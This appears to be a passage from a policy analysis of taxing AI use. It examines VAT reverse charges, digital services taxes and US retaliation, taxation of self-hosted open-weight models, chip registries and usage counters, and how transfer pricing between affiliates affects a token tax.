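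This system collected over €3 billion in 2015, its first year in this form, and about €4.5 billion in 2018, according to the European Commission. Those figures cover digital services sold to consumers across borders, including sales from one EU country to another. Many American technology companies sold to Europeans from Ireland or Luxembourg, so the totals don't separate European sellers from foreign ones. Since 2021 the system has also covered goods, so later totals are much larger and harder to compare. The early figures still show that large sellers will register and pay tax in countries where they have no office.

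#### When the business buyer reports the tax

A foreign provider doesn't normally charge VAT to a business. The buyer calculates the tax and reports it on its own return, a procedure called the reverse charge. Suppose a British shoe manufacturer and a British insurer each buy $3 million of inference from an American provider. Each reports $600,000 in VAT. The shoe manufacturer reclaims it on the same return and pays nothing. The insurer can't reclaim the tax and has to pay it, because its policies are exempt from VAT.

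The reverse charge is therefore weakest when the buyer would save money by not reporting the purchase. The shoe manufacturer gains nothing by leaving the purchase off its VAT return, while the insurer would save $600,000. A British provider would have added the VAT to the insurer's invoice and reported the sale, but the American provider files no British return that the tax authority could check against the insurer's.

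The insurer would still want to record the purchase in its accounts. At Britain's 25 percent corporate tax rate, deducting the $3 million from its profits would save it $750,000, more than the VAT it could avoid. An auditor could therefore compare its expenses with its VAT return. That check works less well for a charity or a public hospital, which may owe no corporate tax and so not need the deduction.

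If businesses couldn't reclaim an AI tax, the shoe manufacturer and every other business buyer would, like the insurer, save money by not reporting their foreign AI purchases. A government could respond by requiring large foreign providers to register for business sales as well as consumer sales.

India tried another solution with a tax on online advertising. From 2016, Indian businesses had to withhold 6 percent of what they paid foreign companies for ads, and a business that didn't withhold the tax couldn't deduct the cost of the ads from its profits. For the American insurer, losing the deduction on $3 million of inference would cost $630,000, so it would have little reason to avoid a $90,000 tax. India has since dropped the tax, though under American pressure, according to Bloomberg Government's opinion article *It's Time to Abandon Digital Services Taxes for a Superior System* (2026).

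### Uganda's social media tax

Uganda tried to collect a digital tax through users' internet connections instead of through the seller. In July 2018 it began charging 200 shillings a day, about 5 US cents, for access to WhatsApp, Facebook, Twitter and similar services. Mobile networks blocked the services until users paid. Many Ugandans turned to virtual private networks (VPNs), which send encrypted traffic through another server, so the mobile network couldn't see which service they were using.

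The Uganda Revenue Authority expected 284 billion shillings in the first fiscal year but collected 49.5 billion, or 17 percent of that. The amount collected equals what 678,000 people would have paid if they had bought access every day.

Boxell and Steinert-Threlkeld (2022), in *Taxing Dissent*, compared Uganda with similar countries and estimated that the tax reduced the number of Twitter users who posted with a location in Uganda by 13 percent. The fall was larger among poorer and less frequent users. The 13 percent fall is much smaller than the 83 percent shortfall in revenue, so many people probably kept using social media without paying. The government's forecast may also have been too high, and some people may have paid only on the days they most wanted access. In 2021 Uganda replaced the tax with a 12 percent tax on internet data, which users pay even if they use a VPN.

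A VPN is less useful against a tax that the AI provider adds to the bill. It can make a subscriber in Kampala appear to be in Nairobi, but it doesn't change where the subscriber's bank card was issued. A percentage tax on a free chatbot would be zero, so its users would have nothing to avoid.

### When the customer can choose its address

A multinational, unlike a household, can easily change the country in which it receives its bills. Suppose the American insurer belongs to a group that also has a company in Dublin. The Dublin company signs the contract with the AI provider, receives the $3 million in invoices, and charges the American insurer $3.3 million for "claims technology". The billed user is now Irish, even though the AI still settles American claims.

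If the invoice determines where the tax is owed, the United States loses $90,000 at a rate of 3 percent, or $300,000 at 10 percent. It also loses information about the insurer, which would no longer appear in the provider's yearly report.

Irwin and colleagues' proposal largely avoids this problem because it exempts business purchases, so the group would have no tax to save. Their reply to Luckey works for consumer sales, but not for a tax or reporting rule meant to cover the AI that replaced the insurer's 100 analysts.

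The origin of the requests wouldn't settle the question either, because claims software usually runs on a cloud server, which could be in Dublin even if every policyholder lives in Ohio. Britain's digital services tax applies to revenue from British users wherever a company books it, according to TaxWatch's *Under threat* (2025). A social network's user is the person looking at the screen, but the user of the insurer's AI could be the Dublin company, the American claims manager or the policyholder, so the law would have to define the user.

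VAT deals with this by taxing the charge between the two companies. The Swedish insurance group Skandia bought computer services through an American company, which passed them on to its branch in Sweden. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that VAT was due in Sweden on these services when the American company supplied them to the branch, and that the Swedish companies registered for VAT together with the branch had to account for it.

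An AI tax could apply to the Dublin company's $3.3 million charge in the same way. But VAT covers almost every kind of service, so it rarely matters what the charge was for. For an AI tax, the authorities would have to work out how much of the "claims technology" was AI, using a price set between two related companies.

### Digital services taxes and retaliation

Taxing foreign technology companies where their users live has already caused trade disputes. Digital services taxes apply to large companies' revenue from online services such as advertising, search and marketplaces. According to EconoFact, the companies owe them even without a physical presence in the country, which corporate income tax usually requires. Britain and around 30 other countries have introduced these taxes over the past decade, according to TaxWatch.

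The receipts in the table come from CCIA's *2026 Status of Key Digital Services Taxes* (2026). CCIA, a lobby group for technology companies, opposes the taxes but takes most of the figures from government statistics.

| Country | Tax | Receipts in 2025 | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2% on search engines, social media and marketplaces | $1.25 billion | In force; government open to discussing it with the US |
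| France | 3% on advertising, online platforms and user data | $875 million (estimate) | In force; considering an expansion |
| Italy | 3% on advertising, online platforms and user data | $720 million | In force; domestic revenue threshold removed |
| Spain | 3% on advertising, online platforms and data transfers | $463 million | In force |
| Austria | 5% on online advertising | $155 million | In force |
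| Canada | 3% on large technology companies | – | Repealed in March |
| Poland | 3% on the largest technology companies | – | Draft bill published in July |
| Belgium | 3% on certain digital services | – | Bill introduced in June |

The five taxes in force raised about $3.5 billion in 2025. The British Treasury found that its tax had little or no error or fraud and cost very little to administer, according to Tax Justice UK's *Don't cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026). In that letter, campaigners and a teachers' union urged the government to keep the tax and extend it to AI companies. At 2 percent, an AI provider would owe $60,000 on a British insurer's $3 million bill, a tenth of the VAT.

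The main obstacle is American opposition. On June 26, 2026, President Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies, and said the tariff would override existing trade deals. Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court had struck down his "reciprocal" tariffs in February. He would probably need a different legal basis for this one. One option is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows retaliation against unfair foreign practices after an investigation. According to the Tax Foundation, he used such investigations against digital services taxes in his first term.

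American trade threats have led some countries to repeal or reconsider their digital services taxes. Canada repealed its tax after Trump moved to cut off trade talks over it (Bloomberg Tax, *Canada Officially Rescinds Its Digital Tax As Part of New Budget*, 2026). In August, Britain signalled that it was willing to reconsider its own tax after American officials said the tariff threat was "not a bluff" (Ventura, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*, 2026). The United States imported about $68 billion of British goods in 2024, more than 50 times what the British tax raises in a year.

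Poland expected its tax to raise 31.7 billion zloty over ten years, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji chce nowego podatku* (2026). Two weeks after the draft came out, Telepolis.pl's *Google i Facebook nadal będą drwić z Polski?* reported that the government might shelve it to protect relations with Washington.

The EU as a whole has been firmer. It refused to back down after the June threat (Stan, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*, 2026), and the European Commission is considering an EU-wide tax (TaxProf Blog, *Mocking Up the Digital Services Tax War Games*, 2026). Irwin and colleagues expect such resistance to protect a token tax. They propose that a "coalition of the willing" adopt it together, and point out that the EU passed its privacy law and AI Act despite American opposition. But an EU-wide digital tax has already failed once because it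 needed every member's agreement, and a token tax could fail for the same reason.

Exempting smaller AI companies could make retaliation more likely. Digital services taxes have similar revenue thresholds, so large American companies pay most of them. Cipollini (2025), a tax scholar at the University of Amsterdam, analyzes how such taxes may count as discrimination under the World Trade Organization's agreement on services, even though they don't single out any nationality. Ordinary VAT is easier to defend because domestic sellers charge it too.

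An international agreement would remove much of the conflict. In August 2026 the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, proposed an international token tax in *Taxing times*. According to The National, Ben Ansell, the Oxford professor who wrote it, thinks Britain would struggle to introduce one alone, because British companies would pay a tax that their foreign rivals didn't, and American and Chinese AI companies would have to accept continuous audits for Britain's benefit. The record on digital taxes is discouraging. In 2023, 138 countries and territories agreed to hold off on new digital services taxes until at least 2025 while they negotiated a replacement, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Bloomberg Tax's *UK Studies Global Deal on Digital Taxes by 2027 Amid OECD Delays* (2025) reports that Britain's target date for that replacement has since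 slipped from 2024 to 2027.

### Importing finished work

Even an international agreement to tax inference where the customer is located would leave a gap if some countries stayed out. If the Philippine claims firm buys $3 million of inference, it is the customer, so the Philippines has the right to tax the purchase. The American insurer buys only claims decisions. The same gap arises when a company imports code, a market report or a subscription to foreign software with AI built in.

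The EU faced a similar problem with carbon. European steelmakers pay for their emissions, so buyers had a reason to import steel from countries where producers don't. Since January 2026, imports of steel, cement, aluminum and a few other products have carried a charge for the emissions from making them:

charge = embedded emissions × (EU carbon price − carbon price paid abroad)

For 1,000 tonnes of steel that released 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide each, at an EU price of €80 and with no carbon price abroad, the charge is €160,000. The actual charge is lower for now because European producers still receive some free permits. An equivalent charge for AI would be:

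charge = AI spending on the imported work × (domestic tax rate − rate paid abroad)

If the Philippines had no AI tax, a 3 percent American tax would come to $90,000 for the Philippine firm's work. To calculate it, the American authorities would need to know how much the firm spent on AI for this insurer rather than for its other customers. They would also need to know about the AI that the firm's suppliers used and any tax they had already paid. The firm would have to open its records to a foreign government or hire an auditor whom that government trusted.

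When an importer doesn't have a steelmaker's actual emissions, the EU can use a standard figure. This works reasonably well because chemistry limits how much the emissions from a given process can vary. AI use has no such limit, so the number of tokens used to write the same contract memo can vary nearly twentyfold, and a lawyer might have written it without any AI. A standard charge on every imported memo would in practice be a tariff on legal services.

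VAT doesn't require these measurements because it doesn't depend on how the work was done. If the Philippine firm charged a British insurer $4 million for settling its claims, the insurer would owe $800,000 in VAT whether the firm used AI or 100 analysts. This protects tax revenue when AI work is imported, but it doesn't discourage foreign firms from using AI instead of people.

The incentive to import finished work grows with the tax rate. Few insurers would move a claims department overseas to save $90,000 a year, because finding a reliable firm and transferring the files could easily cost more. At the 100 percent rate that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model produced for the insurer, moving would save $3 million a year. A tax high enough to slow automation at home would also give companies a strong reason to automate the same work abroad.

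## Running open-weight models on one's own hardware

If the insurer downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, it buys no tokens, so there is no bill to which a provider could add a tax. No provider lists the insurer in its yearly report of customers either. A purchase from abroad at least involves a payment and a foreign seller that might register for the tax. When the insurer hosts the model itself, its software can still count every token, but no other company has a count to compare with it.

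Many companies, called hosts below, run open-weight models on their own servers and sell the tokens, so people can use these models without self-hosting. A government can tax the hosts' token sales like any others.

### Who outside the company still has a record

| Where the model runs | Who outside has a record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips rented in the cloud | Compute provider | Customer, type of chip, hours and price | Which model ran and how many tokens it processed |
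| Servers the company owns | Server seller; electricity supplier | One purchase, perhaps years ago; the building's total electricity | How busy the servers are, and with what |
| Laptops, desktops and phones | In practice, nobody | The sale of an ordinary computer | Any use of AI |

The rental platform Airbnb belongs in the first row. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), it runs customized versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on an American service provider's infrastructure. One of them powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb has paid Alibaba nothing for the models, so a tax on model providers' sales would miss this work. A tax on rented computing could still apply to what Airbnb pays the service provider.

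A company that owns its servers might keep them in someone else's data center, where the operator usually measures the power they draw. If the servers are in the company's own building, the best record held by anyone outside the company is that of the original sale.

### When self-hosting pays

A company saves money by self-hosting if

(yearly cost of hardware, staff and power) / (millions of tokens per year) < provider's price per million + tax per million

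Suppose the company runs the 70-billion-parameter model from the contract review on a server with eight H100 chips. The server costs $250,000, lasts four years and draws 10 kilowatts, including cooling. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, hardware and power come to $80,000 a year. Half of an engineer's time adds $100,000, for a total of $180,000. If the server never sits idle, it can process about 400 billion tokens a year on work like the contract review.

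Hosts have typically charged between 10 cents and $1 per million tokens for models of this size, so the price used here is 50 cents. The table gives the yearly cost for three companies. The last is the insurer, which uses 600 billion tokens a year and needs two servers.

| | 6 billion tokens | 250 billion tokens | 600 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own servers | $180,000 | $180,000 | $260,000 |
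| Host, no tax | $3,000 | $125,000 | $300,000 |
| Host, 3% tax | $3,090 | $128,750 | $309,000 |
| Host, 50 cents per million | $6,000 | $250,000 | $600,000 |
| Cheapest | Host in every case | Host, except with the 50-cent charge | Own servers in every case |

A tax changes the decision only when the company's own cost lies between the untaxed price and the taxed one. With a 3 percent tax, that range is 50 to 51.5 cents per million tokens, so almost no company falls inside it. With the 50-cent charge, the range is 50 cents to $1. One server pays for itself at 360 billion tokens a year without a tax, 350 billion with the 3 percent tax and 180 billion with the 50-cent charge. Few companies could keep a server busy enough to reach the first two figures, but a host can because it fills its machines with many customers' requests.

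The insurer could also easily lose its advantage from owning servers. If it needed four servers to handle the rush of claims after a storm, its own cost would rise to $420,000, and self-hosting would be worthwhile only under the 50-cent charge. The same would be true if it rented 16 chips around the clock at $2.50 an hour each, since the rent and the engineer would cost about $450,000 a year.

Changing models would save the insurer far more than avoiding either tax. It now pays $3 million a year for a closed model. A host would charge $300,000 for an open-weight model, assuming it did the job equally well with the same number of tokens. The $2.7 million saving is 30 times the 3 percent tax on the insurer's present bill and nine times the 50-cent charge. After the switch, the 3 percent tax would add only $9,000 to the host's bill, but the 50-cent charge would double it to $600,000.

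Companies whose agents reread the same text would have an even stronger reason to stop using a hosting service if the charge counted cached tokens in full. In the earlier physics example, the 50-cent charge would have been about 14 times what it cost to use DeepSeek's model.

### How many companies use open-weight models

No one has a reliable count of self-hosting, because there are no sales to add up. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese open-weight models, calls measuring their adoption "inherently hard". OpenRouter's figures cover only requests that pass through its service. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises Congress on China, found that Qwen had the largest model ecosystem on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. But that doesn't show how much the models are used, since a company might use a downloaded model for years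 or never run it.

The most detailed evidence on business use comes from a joint investigation that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published on November 20. It concludes that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track because companies can rename a model, adapt it and build it into other products. The committees examined Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding and taking inventory among the uses.

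DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operation, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Like Airbnb, it had paid no Chinese developer. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. A company that moved to its own servers to avoid a tax might therefore stay there long after Congress repealed the tax.

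The committees picked only three companies, as illustrations, so the investigation can't establish how common the practice is. It does show how an authority can learn about self-hosting without a meter. The committees requested documents, briefings and written answers, and learned which models the companies ran and what they used them for. This took seven months, so a tax authority could use the same method for an audit but not for every business in the country.

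#### How far open models lag

Self-hosting threatens a token tax only if open-weight models are good enough for the work. Yusuf Mahmood, a witness before the House select committee in April 2026, put China's best AI about seven months behind America's. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* describes a narrow gap between the Chinese model Kimi K3 and the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

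The House committees say it is no longer safe to assume a six-month lag in areas such as cybersecurity. In September an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. This implies a lag of about five months, so the gap has narrowed less than the committees' wording suggests.

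A lag of five to seven months hardly matters to the insurer. If a closed model could settle its claims last spring, an open-weight model can probably do so by winter. The lag matters more for work that needs the best model available, such as difficult research. Companies doing that work would probably keep using a provider and paying the tax.

Open-weight models may not stay free. The House committees note that new licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements with the developer, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If developers charged a license fee, a government could tax the sale, and the seller would have a record of the customer. The fee would not depend on the number of tokens used unless the developer could count them.

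### Exempting open models or taxing the deployer

Mark Cuban would exempt open-source models and AI that people run on their own devices, to avoid holding back innovation, according to Digital Today. Exempting personal devices would give up little revenue. A laptop that generates 20 tokens a second for an hour every working day produces 18 million tokens a year. At 50 cents per million tokens, the charge would be $9, and collecting it would require a government meter on every laptop.

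The exemption for open-source models could be much larger if it covers hosts. The company with 250 billion tokens could then keep using its host untaxed, so it would have no reason to buy a server. But customers of closed models could also escape the charge by changing a setting in their software to switch to a hosted open-source model. If the exemption covers only companies that run the models themselves, hosts' customers have the incentive to self-host shown in the table.

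Either version strengthens Palmer Luckey's objection that the tax would favor foreign models. The House committees found that the United States has no open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market demands. Use of a Chinese open-weight model in an Ohio data center could therefore be exempt, while use of an American closed model nearby would be taxed at 50 cents per million tokens.

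H.R. 10044 takes the opposite approach. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, a company that uses an open-weight model to reduce workforce costs pays the tax itself. Casar's earlier proposal, *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar, 2026), had no such rule. It called for a tax on AI providers based on both tokens and computing power, with a higher rate for AI used by big corporations, but a company running its own model has no provider to pay that tax.

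The self-hosting insurer would owe tax under the deployer rule, but not much. If the bill's usual formula applies, an insurer that sells no AI and has no related-party transactions owes only the token part of the tax, which starts at 2 percent of the tokens' fair market value. At a hosting company's price of 50 cents per million, the insurer's 600 billion tokens are worth $300,000, so it would owe $6,000 a year. The provider of the closed model it uses now would owe $90,000. The Treasury would also have to decide whether the host or the insurer is the deployer when the host runs the model and the insurer buys the tokens.

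### Proving that AI reduced workforce costs

The insurer's case would be fairly easy, because payroll filings would show the analysts leaving soon after the insurer bought the servers. Internal budgets or an investor presentation could confirm the connection.

Airbnb's use is harder to judge. Besides the assistant, it has a model that summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. If a person needed three minutes for each, the summaries would take 12,500 hours a day, or more than 1,500 full-time shifts. But perhaps no one would have written most of them without AI. Airbnb's payroll and computing bills don't record what it would have done without the model, so they can't be used to determine whether the model reduced its workforce costs.

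A company could also let employees leave without replacing them, or double its sales with the same staff. Its workforce costs wouldn't have fallen, but they would be lower than they would have been without AI. One server might also do the work of a dismissed analyst in the morning and help the remaining employees in the afternoon, so the law would need a way to divide the tokens between the two uses.

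Layoff reports under the disclosure bill that Osmonbekov describes would provide some evidence. But if H.R. 10044 were also law, such a report could amount to an admission that the employer owes tax, so employers that now attribute layoffs to AI might start blaming weak sales instead.

Congress could reverse the burden of proof by presuming that a company uses AI to reduce workforce costs if its payroll falls sharply relative to its revenue after it starts running a model, unless the company shows another cause. That would be easier to enforce, but it would wrongly catch some companies that outsourced work or raised their prices, and it would miss a new insurer that never hired analysts. Taxing all large business users of open-weight models would remove the need to determine why each company uses AI, but it would also tax AI that helps employees.

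### Registering chips, locating them and counting their use

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that self-hosting is a central weakness of their token tax, because no compute provider is between the user and the government. They recommend research on international registries of advanced chips, secure hardware that could verify how companies use the chips, and ways to track them.

#### Registries

A chip registry could record who owns each advanced chip and when it changes hands. An international registry is still a proposal, but a national one could start with ordinary sales records. Server sellers would report large sales to the tax authority, which would compare those reports with the equipment buyers list on their tax returns. The insurer has a reason to list its two servers, because deducting their $500,000 cost saves it $105,000 in corporate tax.

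A registry would show that the insurer owned 16 chips, but not whether it was using them. A government could still tax the purchase, and the options Ramzanali lists include taxes on computer equipment and tariffs on AI chips. To replace a 3 percent tax on the host's bill over four years, a tax on the insurer's servers would have to raise $36,000, or about 7 percent of their price. Replacing the 50-cent charge would require $1.2 million, or 240 percent of the price. A chip tax could therefore replace a low percentage tax, but hosts' customers would bear both taxes unless hosts received a credit.

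Any registry needs a threshold, and small models can run below it. Even the 70-billion-parameter model takes up only about 35 gigabytes when each parameter is stored in 4 bits. Two gaming cards of a type on sale since 2020 can hold it and run the contract review in about three minutes. The insurer would need roughly 100 such pairs to match its two servers, which would be awkward but possible. An 8-billion-parameter model fits on an ordinary laptop.

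#### Location checks

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a signed request from a server whose position is known. Given the speed of signals in optical fiber, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometers from the server. The check could help determine which country may tax a chip, but it can't distinguish between buildings in the same city, and it doesn't show how the chip is used.

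Interest in location checks on chips comes mainly from efforts to stop chip smuggling. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require some form of location verification on exported advanced chips. In December 2025 Nvidia described optional software that lets data center operators monitor their own chips, including where they are, but a company that wanted to hide its chips could choose not to use it. Older chips without a protected key can't sign a reply that an authority could trust, and a chip cut off from the internet can't reply at all.

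#### Usage counters

A counter inside the chip could add up the hours the chip is busy or the calculations it performs, then cryptographically sign the total. Chips already report how busy they are and how much energy they use, but the owner controls the software that reads and stores those figures. Researchers are still working on counters that the owner can't reset or bypass, and on secure hardware that could attest to token counts.

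Even a perfect counter of busy hours would give only a loose estimate of tokens. The insurer's 16 chips would be busy for a combined 104,000 hours or so a year, enough to generate 75 billion tokens or process about a trillion input tokens. The counter would be better suited to a tax on chip time, provided lawmakers also decided how to treat a chip used for other work, such as weather forecasting, for half the year.

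Manufacturers could add such counters only to new chips. Companies could go on using the old ones, which would become more valuable because nobody metered them. Most of the old servers would eventually wear out, but if the tax exempted gaming cards, people could still run small models on them without paying it.

### Electricity as a fallback

Electricity meters are already in place, and they measure the power used by old chips as well as new ones. Current proposals to use those readings or tax the electricity target large sites. Leddy notes that the tax in H.R. 10102 would apply only to data centers with more than 1 megawatt of capacity. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI companies partly on the energy their data centers use, which would leave out an insurer running its own model. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) calls for data center operators to be open about their electricity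 and water needs so that communities can decide whether to accept them. In October, Bramwell (2026) reported in *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers* that Wyden was still pursuing his tax on data centers. The August version of that tax exempted corporate IT departments.

The insurer's two servers draw 20 kilowatts, a fiftieth of the threshold in H.R. 10102. A company could run 100 such servers without exceeding it. Those 100 servers could process about 40 trillion tokens a year, and Cuban's charge on that many tokens would be $20 million.

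Lowering the threshold to 20 kilowatts would bring in supermarkets, workshops and office buildings, and the authority would have to work out which of them ran AI. A steady overnight load suggests servers, but it could also come from refrigerators or an ordinary file server. A company with solar panels or its own generator could keep part of its use off the supplier's meter.

A company's total electricity use might not rise when AI replaces people. An American office uses very roughly 12 kilowatt-hours per square foot a year, so if each of the insurer's 100 analysts had 150 square feet, their floor used about 180,000 kilowatt-hours a year. The two servers use 175,000. If the insurer emptied the floor and ran the servers in the basement, its electricity bill would hardly change.

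## Internal use and prices set between related companies

A percentage tax needs a price, and a company that runs its own AI model for its own work doesn't set one. Companies in the same group do invoice each other, but they can charge almost any price because the money stays in the group.

### Work that nobody sells

Irwin and colleagues define a token tax as a surcharge at the point of sale, so it wouldn't apply to tokens that a company produces for itself. AI developers have the most to gain from this because they use their own models to write software, run experiments and produce training data. They rarely publish how much they do this.

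Meta's internal leaderboard recorded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days in 2026, 1,200 times what the insurer uses in a month. At $5 per million, those tokens would cost $300 million from an outside provider. A 3 percent tax on that sale would be $9 million a month, but there would be no tax if Meta's own models produced the tokens.

Free products leave an even larger amount of AI use without a price. In October 2025 Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its models were processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month. Customers directly used 7 billion tokens a minute through its programming interface, or about 300 trillion a month. Much of the rest went into Google's own products, such as the summaries in its search results.

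A tax that left out internal use would favor AI developers that enter other industries. If the insurer's provider opened an insurance company and settled claims with its own model, it would owe nothing on that work. It would still owe $90,000 a year on the $3 million of inference it sells to the insurer, now its competitor.

A law could treat internal use as a sale. American excise law already does this for fishing rods. A manufacturer that keeps a rod for its own use owes the 10 percent tax as if it had sold the rod, based on the normal price of similar rods. The same rule could tax a developer's internal use of a model based on the price outsiders pay for it. But developers often use a model for months before releasing it, and they never release some models. For an unreleased model, the tax authority would have to base the tax on a similar one, even though prices can vary widely among one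 developer's models.

The law would also have to distinguish internal use from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to practice problems and a program rewards the good ones. Writing those answers is inference, but its purpose is to train the model. According to Leddy, H.R. 10044 defines tokens as discrete units of data, which seems broad enough to include practice answers. If the Treasury excluded them, developers would have a reason to label other research as training.

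Economists who would exempt business purchases from an AI tax would presumably also exempt a developer's own use of AI for research and coding, since that work is an input to something else. A reporting duty would be easier to defend than a tax, because a developer can report how many tokens it used without putting a price on them. However, no customer would have a record to check the developer's count against.

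### The arm's-length rule

The prices that related companies charge each other determine where a group earns its taxable profit, so tax authorities have long dealt with them. Irwin and colleagues warn that AI companies can move ownership of their digital assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. In *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) expect AI companies to follow the aggressive example of earlier technology companies unless Congress stops them.

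The standard response is the arm's-length rule, which requires related companies to deal with each other on the terms unrelated companies would have agreed to in similar circumstances, as Chambers' *Transfer Pricing 2026* (2026) explains. The Code of Federal Regulations (2025) lists several ways to find an arm's-length price for a service. The most direct is to use the price unrelated companies pay for a comparable service. Another is to take the cost of supplying the service and add the profit margin an independent supplier would earn.

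Suppose an AI developer supplies an affiliate with 20 trillion tokens a year. At the list price of $5 per million, they are worth $100 million. They cost the developer $30 million to supply, and it charges the affiliate that cost plus 8 percent:

$30 million × 1.08 = $32.4 million

A 3 percent tax would be $3 million on the list price but $972,000 on the price the affiliate pays. The group avoids about two-thirds of the tax while keeping its servers where they are and reporting every token.

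The group might be able to set a slightly lower charge. Under the American "services cost method", groups can charge for some low-value services at cost, with no margin, according to *Transfer Pricing 2026* (Spencer, Boylan and colleagues, 2026). The method is meant for routine support, including some information technology services. If the group persuaded the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that its inference was ordinary computer support, the charge would be $30 million and the tax $900,000.

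### Which method suits inference

Comparable sales are the better starting point when the developer sells the same model to outsiders. Inference has a public price list, unlike most services that groups supply internally. But a customer that spends $100 million a year rarely pays the list price, and the affiliate could argue for every discount that an unrelated customer of its size would get. The table applies some plausible discounts one after another.

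| Basis for the price | Charge to the affiliate | 3% tax |
|---|---|---|
| List price | $100 million | $3.00 million |
| Half the work can wait, at half price | $75 million | $2.25 million |
| 20% discount for volume as well | $60 million | $1.80 million |
| List price also halves in the middle of the year | $45 million | $1.35 million |
| Cost plus 8% | $32.4 million | $0.97 million |

Any of these discounts may be legitimate. A tax authority could use the log to check the discount for work that can wait, but volume discounts are negotiated privately. It could demand the developer's other large contracts, though each might include different models, guarantees and minimum purchases. Prices also fall, so a price that was fair in January may be twice the going rate by December. Two unrelated companies might have fixed the price for the year or let it follow the list price, and the group can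 claim whichever arrangement gives the lower tax.

Adding a margin to cost avoids the search for similar contracts, but the result depends on which costs count. The $30 million in the example covers chips, electricity and staff. Suppose the model also cost $1 billion to train, and the affiliate will use 4 percent of the tokens it ever produces. The affiliate's share of the training cost is $40 million. Including it raises the charge, with the 8 percent margin, to $75.6 million and the tax to $2.27 million. Raising the margin to 20 percent on the original $30 million would add only about $108,000 to the tax. An authority should therefore worry more about the costs a group leaves out than about its margin.

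International guidance is moving away from relying on cost. In 2026, the OECD, whose transfer pricing guidelines many countries follow, published draft revisions to its chapter on services within groups. The draft accepts a role for methods that aren't based on cost, according to the accounting firm KPMG (2026). The consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal (2026) adds that labels such as "administrative services" should not determine how a group sets its price, which would weaken the argument that inference is just computer support. Groups can still charge cost plus a margin, but the firm's later analysis of the draft concludes that this method should no longer go unchallenged and that groups should give more thought to comparable prices and profit splits.

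A profit split divides the two companies' combined profit according to what each contributed. It might suit a developer and an affiliate that built a product together, but it requires someone to decide how much of the profit came from the model. Pricing inference rarely requires that much judgment if unrelated customers can buy the same model.

For open-weight models, cost plus a margin works reasonably well. Hosts of the same model compete on price, so the market price is probably close to the cost of running it. The two main methods then produce similar prices, so less tax is in dispute.

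#### Dividing a shared bill

A corporate group often runs one AI system for several affiliates and has to divide the cost among them. KPMG notes that the OECD draft distinguishes between charging an affiliate directly for a service and dividing a shared cost by formula. Inference is unusually easy to charge directly because the software can record which affiliate sent each request.

A formula gives the group more choice. Suppose the system costs $90 million a year, and the American affiliate earns a third of the group's revenue but uses a fifth of the tokens. The affiliate's share of the cost is $30 million if the group allocates it by revenue and $18 million if it allocates it by tokens. At cost plus 8 percent, allocating by tokens instead of revenue cuts the tax from $972,000 to about $583,000.

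Groups can sometimes change the formulas they use to divide costs among affiliates after the fact. The tax-news service RegFollower reports that IRS lawyers, in a memorandum dated January 2026, concluded that a multinational could retroactively replace a broad formula based on revenue with a more detailed one for each division. The new formula had to trace costs more precisely to the affiliates that benefited. That condition is sensible for income tax, but a usage tax would give groups another reason to look for a formula that lowers their tax.

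#### Lending the model instead

The developer could also stop selling inference to its affiliate and instead charge it a license fee to run a copy of the model. The affiliate's use would then be internal.

Tax law already has trouble classifying a similar exchange. *AI Training Data and Transfer Pricing* (Pastore, Osborn and Giardelli, 2026) discusses groups that obtain training data from a foreign affiliate. The exchange could count as a sale of tangible property, a transfer of intangible property or a service, and each has its own pricing rules. A copied model raises much the same question. H.R. 10044 covers companies that transfer large models as well as those that sell access to them, so it might cover a license too. But the license would need a price, and a developer that doesn't license its model to outsiders has no comparable sale to base it on.

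### When income tax pulls the other way

A low transfer price can increase a group's income tax by more than it saves in AI tax. Suppose the developer is in Ireland, where large groups pay 15 percent income tax, and its affiliate is in the United States, where the rate is 21 percent. If the developer charges the affiliate $32.4 million instead of $100 million, the group saves $2.03 million in a 3 percent American AI tax based on where the customer is. But the lower price also moves $67.6 million of profit from Ireland to the United States, which adds $4.06 million in income tax.

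If the developer is American and the affiliate Irish, the low price saves income tax as well. The group would gain $6.08 million in total if the United States also taxed American providers' foreign sales. The IRS would have good reason to challenge the price with or without an AI tax.

A group whose companies are all American is the most likely to be overlooked. It can usually file one federal income tax return, on which charges between its members largely cancel out. The price members charge each other for inference therefore has almost no effect on the group's income tax, and the IRS has had little reason to examine that price. Under an AI tax, $2.03 million would depend on it, and the tax authority would have few past disputes to draw on.

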